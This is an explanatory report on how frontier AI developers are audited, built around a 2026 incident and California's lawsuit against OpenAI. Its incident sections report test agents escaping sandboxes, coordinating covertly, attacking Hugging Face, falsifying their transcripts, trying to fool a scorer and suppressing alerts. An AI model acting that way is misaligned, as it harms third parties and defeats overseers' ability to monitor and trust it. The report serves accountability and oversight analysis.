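# What oversight of AI developers examines: rule-breaking and incidents, or the capacity to keep AI safe

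## What an audit of an AI developer can examine

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier AI while it is within a year of the best on a broad set of capability tests. The paper uses capability rather than spending or computing power on the grounds that capability tracks the risks more closely. Under this definition, a company leaves the group if its models fall more than a year behind the best.

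AI developers also work to keep their models from doing damage. Researchers study why models misbehave and how to correct them. Before a release, test teams check whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a network, and then whether the safeguards against such uses work. Once a model is running, monitoring software tracks its activity and raises alerts for people to read. Security staff guard the model's weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Somebody also needs the authority to delay a launch when the results are bad, but that authority is easily weakened. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. Many developers set out part of this work in a safety framework, a published document listing the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve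 companies had such a document in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

Several groups examine this work. Regulators and prosecutors act under a statute. Evaluators hired by the developer test a model or check the developer's own tests. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Outside graders, including campaign groups and academics, score companies using what the companies make public. Most outside assessment still relies on public material, and Brundage and colleagues point out that such material rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a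 bad result.

### Rules, safeguards and means

A compliance audit checks whether a company kept a law, a contract or its own published commitments. A controls audit checks whether its safeguards, such as monitoring or isolated test environments, are well designed and work as intended. A capacity review assesses whether the company has enough safety research, staff, computing power, infrastructure and internal authority for the risks it is taking. Auditors in other fields have long done versions of all three.

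Government auditors distinguish compliance audits from performance audits. INTOSAI, the world association of national audit offices, defines a compliance audit in its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) as a test against "authorities", which include laws, regulations, policies, established codes and agreed terms. A developer's safety framework fits on that list. A performance audit examines whether programmes and institutions work economically, efficiently and effectively, and whether there is room for improvement, so an agency that obeys every rule that binds it can still do badly in one. The auditor also looks for the causes of any shortcomings.

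The American rules divide audits less neatly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, publishes them in the Yellow Book. *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Under *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, GAO's guide to the kinds of work the standards cover, one performance audit can examine effectiveness, internal controls and compliance, and can also include "prospective analysis", in which auditors draw conclusions from forecasts, budgets and assumptions about future events. Prospective analysis is the closest thing in the Yellow Book to a capacity review. INTOSAI lists "future resource requirements" among the subjects on which an audit office may report.

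GAO's *High Risk List* (2025) is an even plainer precedent. It names 38 areas of federal activity with serious weaknesses, and an agency must satisfy five criteria before GAO takes an area off the list. One criterion is capacity, which GAO describes as the "people and resources" to resolve the risk. GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met. The precedent is limited because public-sector auditing starts from an agency's duty to account to the public for the taxpayers' money it spends. An AI developer spends money from investors and customers, so the case for examining its resources has to rest on the danger to people outside the company.

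The second distinction, between a control's design and its operation, comes from financial auditing. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a listed company's controls over its financial reporting, the auditor tests both for each important control. The auditor assesses whether the control would prevent or catch a serious error if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed. The auditor also checks whether the control runs as designed in practice, and whether the person running it has the competence and authority to do so. The PCAOB ranks the ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own.

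Homewood and colleagues draw a related distinction for AI between a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework, and an adequacy review, in which the outsider judges whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risks. An adequacy review covers the design half of a controls audit and much of a capacity review. Their paper deals only with compliance reviews.

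### An example: ten reviewers and a tenfold rise

A hypothetical developer promises in its safety framework that staff will review every monitoring alert within 24 hours. Its monitors raise 400 alerts a day. It has ten reviewers who can each clear 50 a day, so the team can clear 500 if all ten work every day. The company is about to deploy many more AI agents, and it forecasts that alerts will grow tenfold within a year, to 4,000 a day.

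A compliance auditor asks for the log of the past 90 days. It holds 36,000 alerts, and reviewers opened 36 of them late, all on one weekend when the queueing software failed. The promise covers every alert, so the company broke it 36 times. But auditors who follow INTOSAI judge compliance "in all material respects", and one late alert in a thousand would probably pass. The auditor reports that the company kept its commitment, with one exception. The auditor doesn't consider the forecast, because the promise doesn't cover next year's staffing.

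A controls auditor first checks whether the control's design is adequate. An AI agent can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon, so if the control is meant to prevent harm, a 24-hour deadline for reviewing alerts may be too long, even if staff always meet it. The auditor then tests how the control operates in practice by re-examining 200 alerts that reviewers had closed, and finds that 12 deserved a closer look. That error rate of 6 per cent implies about 24 wrongly closed alerts a day, though with a sample of 200 the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 40. The auditor would also want to know whether a reviewer who sees something alarming may switch the agent off or must find a manager first.

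This auditor would probably notice the tenfold rise if trained on financial controls. The PCAOB lists changes in volume as a factor that makes a control riskier, and it tells auditors to consider expected future volume when they judge how much error a weakness might let through. But that second instruction applies only to a weakness the auditor has already found, and the opinion describes the controls on a particular date, when ten people can handle 400 alerts.

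A capacity reviewer starts from the forecast of 4,000 alerts a day by the end of the year, which would take 80 reviewers reading 50 each. If alerts grow by a steady percentage, they pass the 500 a day that the team can read after about five weeks, and a queue starts to form. In the eighth week the wait passes 24 hours, and by the end of the year 3,500 more alerts arrive each day than the team can read. If hiring and training a reviewer takes four months, the company is already late, even though its record is still nearly spotless. The capacity reviewer would look for evidence that the company has dealt with this: a budget for 70 more people, a filter that safely clears four alerts in five (leaving 800 a day, enough for 16 reviewers), or a named executive who can hold back the new agents until the staff catch up. Without any of these, the capacity reviewer would report a shortfall.

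The company will object that the forecast is a guess, that 24 reviewers will be enough if alerts only triple, and that better monitors might raise fewer false alarms. This is a fair objection, and the capacity reviewer can't settle it by arithmetic. The reviewer has to judge which forecast to plan for and how much margin the danger warrants, and competent people will disagree about both.

The company also has the cheaper option of rewriting the promise to cover only "high-priority" alerts. If there are fewer than 500 of those a day, ten reviewers can keep the new promise indefinitely, and a compliance auditor would find nothing wrong even though seven in eight of all alerts go unread.

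### What sets the scope

Which of these findings anyone obtains depends on the audit's scope, meaning the subject, period, evidence and standard of the examination, and the form of the report. Five things determine the scope, and the first is the mandate, which is the examiner's authority to conduct the examination. A national audit office gets its mandate from law. In what INTOSAI calls direct reporting, the auditor chooses the subject and the criteria, taking risk into account; in an attestation engagement, the organisation measures itself and the auditor checks the result. A prosecutor has strong authority, but it begins from a suspected breach. A hired evaluator has only the authority the contract gives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the industry's own account, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming the developer's tests, trying other methods,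 or supplying expertise that the developer lacks. The developer engages them at the times and in the depth it expects to be useful. None of these functions includes counting the staff who review alerts, and the Forum expressly leaves regulatory compliance and broader auditing outside the paper's scope.

An examiner also needs a standard to measure against. INTOSAI accepts laws, regulations, sound principles and best practice, provided that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable and objective. Safety frameworks often don't meet those conditions. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first framework, which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". A reviewer may have to report that compliance with such wording is impossible to determine, or else confirm compliance with a requirement that almost any conduct would satisfy. Capacity is even harder to assess, because the imaginary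 company's framework contains no figure for how many reviewers are enough. Lawmakers could change this by requiring adequate staffing, and the compliance auditor would then have to judge whether staffing was adequate, as a capacity reviewer does.

Access to evidence also limits what an examiner can assess. The compliance auditor in the example needs a log, while the capacity reviewer needs the forecast, the hiring plan and the budget. These documents reveal the company's plans, and it will be reluctant to hand them over. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. But employees may keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the launch.

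Access also includes time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but received four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the limits. An auditor of financial controls in a comparable position could not have given an opinion, because the PCAOB requires auditors to disclaim an opinion or withdraw when the scope of their work is restricted.

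Auditors want to keep large clients, and Homewood and colleagues warn that this can produce overly favourable reviews, although firms also prefer auditors with a good reputation, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs. Refusing fees does not remove the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies, but it told readers of one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". Accenture, the embedded evaluator at Anthropic, also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. None of this shows that anybody altered a finding. These ties are more likely to affect what gets examined, because an evaluator drafting the terms of the work may leave out a question that the client would refuse.

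The last item is the right to publish. A developer that commissions a review can keep it secret, announce only that it took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. Brundage and colleagues accept redacting confidential material before publication, as long as boards and sometimes regulators receive the full text. Secrecy harms the public more when the finding concerns capacity, because an incident often has a victim who can talk about it, while a staffing shortfall may be known only to the company and the people who read the report.

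### Incidents and shortfalls

A safety incident, an event in which a model or safeguard failed in a way that caused or could have caused harm, is well suited to an audit. It has a date, so the auditor knows which records to request. It usually has a victim, who may hold evidence that the developer does not control, as the model-hosting company Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. There is often a rule against what happened. INTOSAI says the subject of an audit should be identifiable and open to consistent measurement, and incidents by nature come close to this.

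A shortfall in a company's capacity to keep AI safe is harder to examine than an incident or a broken rule. Nobody can name the day when ten reviewers became too few, the people an unread alert would have protected don't know they were affected, and the company may be following every rule. The examiner has to decide how much capacity is enough and defend that judgment against a company that knows its own business better.

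That makes a shortfall hard to examine, but not impossible. GAO grades capacity without waiting for a disaster, and under the PCAOB's approach, the severity of a weak control does not depend on whether an error has occurred. An incident can also lead an investigator to examine capacity, since a reviewer may have missed an alert because they had 400 others to read. Whether the investigator does so depends on the mandate. A prosecutor who can prove that the alert was missed has little need to ask why there were only ten reviewers. Moreover, in the example, the first lasting breach comes in the eighth week, and the hiring that would have prevented it had to begin more than two months before the auditors arrived.

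## The Hugging Face incident: an outside inquiry and a state lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program, and launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* with which the California Attorney General sued the company on 16 November.

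Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and Hugging Face's own losses seem to have been small. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they found the agents had opened was five datasets that looked connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

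### Six days on site

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers while its own investigation was still running. They reported their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and worked for METR on contract.

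OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation of the affair, and its plans to prevent similar incidents. The researchers' summary of their answers to seven questions covers what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, why they joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task, and how they tried to tamper with their own records. These topics all concern the agents, so the inquiry was neither a compliance audit nor a controls audit, though its findings would help somebody conducting either.

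The researchers' first visit lasted two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They gave OpenAI a private report that raised questions about how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to resolve these and run more experiments. Their second report noted that the data was still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August and supplied a broader set of records. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticises the company for the short first visit. The criticism is reasonable, but OpenAI did provide more access each time the researchers reported a gap. The weakness of the arrangement is that the researchers could not require OpenAI to do so.

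By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. To read every transcript in their six days on site, the three of them would each have had to finish more than 70 a day, and the transcripts were extremely long.

So the researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI let them use its models for free, and they used about $400,000 worth. Wijk and colleagues warn that such agents have significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. In a later post on X, found by Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Some findings depend on this output more than others. The figure for the message board's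 size is close to a simple count, but the chart of what the messages were about relies on an automated classifier. The classifier was so bad at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs that the researchers merged the two categories.

The transcripts were also weaker evidence because some of the agents being audited had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one the agents had run. The researchers found this in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the cases they saw were small.

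### What the researchers found

The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, because the weakness specified in the target program could not be exploited. ExploitGym's developers had not intended any task to be impossible. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they tried to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents already had enough to cheat within hours of finding each other, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face.

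By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, and about 60 per cent of the traffic on the board was about it. One agent did much of the organising. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it, so the true share could be from about 17 to 48 per cent.

Hugging Face's investigators, relying on evidence from their own systems, thought the agents were trying to get the benchmark's reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Only the developer held the records that could settle the question, which is a good argument for giving outside investigators access to them.

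OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the public version of the report, though the researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in a general way. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They state at the top that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers made changes to its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

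They knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the report was also posted, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted outside investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted legislation to compel this if companies refuse.

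METR wants later inquiries to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs if possible, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which it expects to take weeks or months. Such an inquiry would cover much of what a controls audit does. But the root causes METR lists are all in the model's training, and an investigator could find them without learning whether the company had enough people monitoring the model.

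### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It drew partly on the outside researchers' work, but they did not see it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. They therefore did not corroborate the points that only OpenAI covered.

IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The company listed its remedies as better-isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, stronger protection for model weights and more monitoring. It also consulted outside firms, including the security company CrowdStrike. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest "significantly more" so that it could intervene faster when a model misbehaves.

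That promise is the closest either newspaper account comes to describing the company's capacity to keep its AI safe. Neither account gives a sum of money, a number of staff or a date, so outsiders can't check the promise. Without knowing the starting level, they also can't judge whether an increase would be enough. If OpenAI had two people watching the test agents in July, for example, it could double that number and still have too few.

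The outside inquiry's questions concerned the agents, so it did not examine staffing, budgets or launch pressure. Press accounts of OpenAI's report describe technical causes and remedies, and they mention no review of those subjects either. Nobody outside the company can tell from what it has published about the incident how many people were on duty while tens of thousands of agents were trying to break into software, or whether any of those people could stop the tests without asking a manager. Nor can outsiders tell whether anyone had asked for more staff or a better sandbox and been refused because a model was due for release. The answers to these questions might be reassuring.

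### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has the power to demand such answers. He opened an investigation in early September and subpoenaed OpenAI either that month, according to the Los Angeles Times, or in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the same day that OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation; OpenAI Group PBC, the business it oversees; and up to 100 parties the state may name later.

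OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reported that the company had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the suit, which leaves more than 50 that it had not. The total counts losses of control as OpenAI reported them, not successful cyberattacks. Bonta told reporters that the incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to CNBC, as reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Without the details, nobody can say how many of the incidents were serious.

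California Attorney General Rob Bonta says he can't get the details. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. By his account, he has seen less of the raw evidence than three researchers whom OpenAI invited. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers looked at one incident and Bonta asked about all of them. But it suggests that an examiner can have the legal power to demand evidence and still not get it, at least until a judge enforces the demand.

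His first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models. He says it had promised strict control and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents were escaping the test environment. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. Besides Hugging Face, the complaint also concerns the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

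The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The attorney general can ask a court to have it removed. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computers connect to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing.

### From incidents to culture

Bonta attributes all this to a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Culture is not a separate offence in either claim, and no California court can find a company liable for haste alone. Bonta has to use the incidents to show that the haste led to something the law forbids, which he might do in several ways.

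The allegation of deception is probably the most direct. If OpenAI told customers that it watched its tests constantly, the number of people watching is evidence of whether that was true. The state need only prove that the statements were likely to mislead, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. Lawyers could ask for shift rotas, alert logs and unfilled vacancies. A capacity reviewer would want much the same material, but the lawyers would compare it with what OpenAI had promised rather than with what the danger requires.

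The claim about unauthorised access is harder to prove. Hacking laws generally apply to somebody who knowingly enters a system without permission, and in this case no person chose the target. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* presents the case as a test of whether developers are responsible for what their autonomous systems do. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known was weak. Evidence about the company's culture would help him. For example, an email in which a manager turned down a stronger sandbox to save a fortnight would be strong evidence of what the company knew.

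For the nuisance claim, the state has to persuade a judge that an attack on one company, in which five datasets were opened, is a sign of danger to the public. It must also answer the good argument that developers remove safeguards during some tests to find out what a model can do without them, and that a company that stopped doing so would know less about its own products. The state can reply that nobody objects to such tests if they are contained and monitored. The dispute would then be about how strong the containment should be and how many people should monitor the tests, which are the first questions in a capacity review.

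Bonta's best evidence about capacity may be an episode after the July attack. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors caught it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, until human reviewers stepped in. The response may have been slow because OpenAI had designed no automatic stop, because the reviewers had a long queue, or because the person who saw the alert lacked the authority to act on it. These faults need different remedies, and an auditor who recorded only that the monitor had detected the escape would miss all of them.

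Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company reported that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. The outside researchers had worried about the same incentive, and a duty to report incidents would be one way to remove it.

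### What a judge could order

The money at stake may be modest. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free computing the outside researchers used. A judge could instead count each misleading statement, for instance, and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

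The injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, matters more. California judges can order whatever is necessary to prevent an unfair practice, and abating a nuisance means removing its source. If the state wins, a judge could bar OpenAI from running models with reduced safeguards on any machine that can reach the internet. The judge could also require an automatic halt when a monitor detects an escape, a prompt report to the attorney general after every loss of control, or an outside expert to check compliance.

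An order of this kind could affect staffing without mentioning it. Suppose the judge required that someone with authority to stop a run respond to any serious alert within 15 minutes, day or night. A week has 168 hours, and an employee covers perhaps 35 of them after holidays and illness, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. If one person can safely watch only a limited number of agents, the number of posts has to rise with the number of agents, and OpenAI would have to hire more people or run fewer tests.

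Judges might hesitate to go that far. They don't know how many agents one person can watch, the industry hasn't agreed on a number, and any fixed figure would soon be out of date. An order about testing would also have little effect on how much computing power OpenAI gives to safety research, or on who in the company can delay a launch. The parties could also settle, and then documents about staffing might never become public.

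### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Bonta's charge of stonewalling.

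If agents escape at every laboratory, OpenAI's culture is a less convincing explanation of why they escaped there. But the reply doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, TheWrap reported. Four days before the state sued, campaign groups brought a case under the same statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order and cites incidents at more than one company. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property.

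AI investment, about half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bonta still sued, but a judge or governor considering a halt to testing would know that it might cost the state money.

No court had ruled on the state's claims by the second half of November 2026. About a week after the filing, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter.

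### Other inquiries, and the promise of 2025

Several other authorities are starting from what went wrong, though their work could lead to questions about resources. Fifteen states have demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI over the July attack, as Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A parliamentary inquiry is also under way in Australia, where OpenAI's models allegedly reached non-public data on government websites in June.

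California had an earlier opportunity to ask about OpenAI's internal arrangements in October 2025, when the company needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure as a more conventional business. Bonta approved the plan after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. This account comes from *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

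The commitment concerns authority inside the company, so it comes closer to addressing the capacity to keep AI safe than anything in the outside inquiry does. But a committee can review and approve a model without the staff or time to find its problems. A review shortly before release would also come too late to prevent an incident like the one in July, when the model at the centre of the attack was still in internal testing.

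Shopifreaks mentions no outside body that checks whether the committee does its work, or how well. Bonta can enforce an agreement he signed, but the first page of his complaint cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes and not the agreement. In May 2026, two months before the attack, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to reopen the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition was mainly concerned that the restructuring did not adequately protect OpenAI's charitable mission and assets, but it also cited evidence of possible governance failures from the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

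## American state laws on AI audits

California's suit against OpenAI relies on two general statutes, but the state also has a law written for frontier developers, *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report their worst incidents to the state, but only Illinois also requires them to hire an independent auditor.

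New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It became law in July.

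### Who must publish what

All three laws apply to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Only a handful of models exceed that figure now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which California and Illinois define as companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York originally defined them by their use of computing power but later switched to a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

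The California and Illinois laws use revenue to decide which frontier developers count as large, which is an odd way to measure danger. A start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on training but has nothing to sell yet isn't a large developer. In both states it must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any frontier model it releases, but it doesn't need a safety framework, and Illinois doesn't require it to hire an auditor. The penalty clauses in both laws also name only large developers. California legislators added the revenue test to spare small companies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July version of the bill.

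In both California and Illinois, a large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" the same ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, the response to incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company. Another is "internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the rest. The ten topics do not include the number of safety staff, their budget, their share of the company's computing power or their research, though a developer may write about these.

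A large developer must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, and the results, when it releases a new model. It sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another schedule it sets. It must not make materially false statements about any of this, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes what it removed and why.

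California's July draft would have made developers disclose how long each outside assessor had with a model before release and what limits the developer had placed on the work. OpenAI, for example, would have had to make public that SecureBio had four days with its Astra model. The final law requires only a summary of the "extent" to which outside evaluators took part.

### Which incidents count

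California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if it causes no harm, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

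California's July draft had covered any theft of weights and any loss of control that damaged property. Under the final wording, OpenAI could argue that even the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable. Nobody was hurt and the losses seem to have been small, so only the clause on deception could apply. Some agents falsified their transcripts. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deceit. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that OpenAI had not built, and lawyers could dispute whether that subverts a developer's monitoring or shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

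In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, but from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's press release, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025). In California and Illinois the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets only an annual summary that doesn't name the companies.

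A staff shortage isn't an incident under any of these definitions, but an employee could still report it to the authorities. California and Illinois protect people who work on the risk of critical incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken a rule. A reviewer who can't keep up with the alerts could therefore go to the attorney general, although it may be hard to show which specific catastrophe the backlog would cause. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

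The penalties are small. California caps them at $1 million per violation. Illinois has the same cap for a first violation and a $3 million cap for later ones. New York's bill originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law cut the first figure to $1 million, which the New York Law Journal calls "modest". Even for a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

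### How California and New York lost their audits

Both states considered an audit duty and dropped it. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required outside auditors to check that developers complied with the law, with a state board setting the auditing standards. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected because he thought the bill covered only the largest models, ignored where people would use them, and lacked a basis in evidence, not because of the audits. He then convened a working group of experts, which in June 2025 recommended independent assessment by third parties.

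SB 53 did not require audits when it came before the committee that July. The committee added an audit requirement and approved the bill 9–0, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. From 2030, large developers would have had to undergo an annual outside audit of their compliance with "their own safety protocols". The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

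The audit duty was gone from SB 53 by the last amendments, on 5 September. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the final bill but gives no reason for the change. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet among the bill's opponents. It also reproduces a letter in which supporters call the bill's demands on large companies minimal compared with what those companies already do voluntarily. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* counts annual audits among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that the new law left out. The bill's backers most likely gave up the audit to win over the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, their previous attempt, but this is an inference from the timing.

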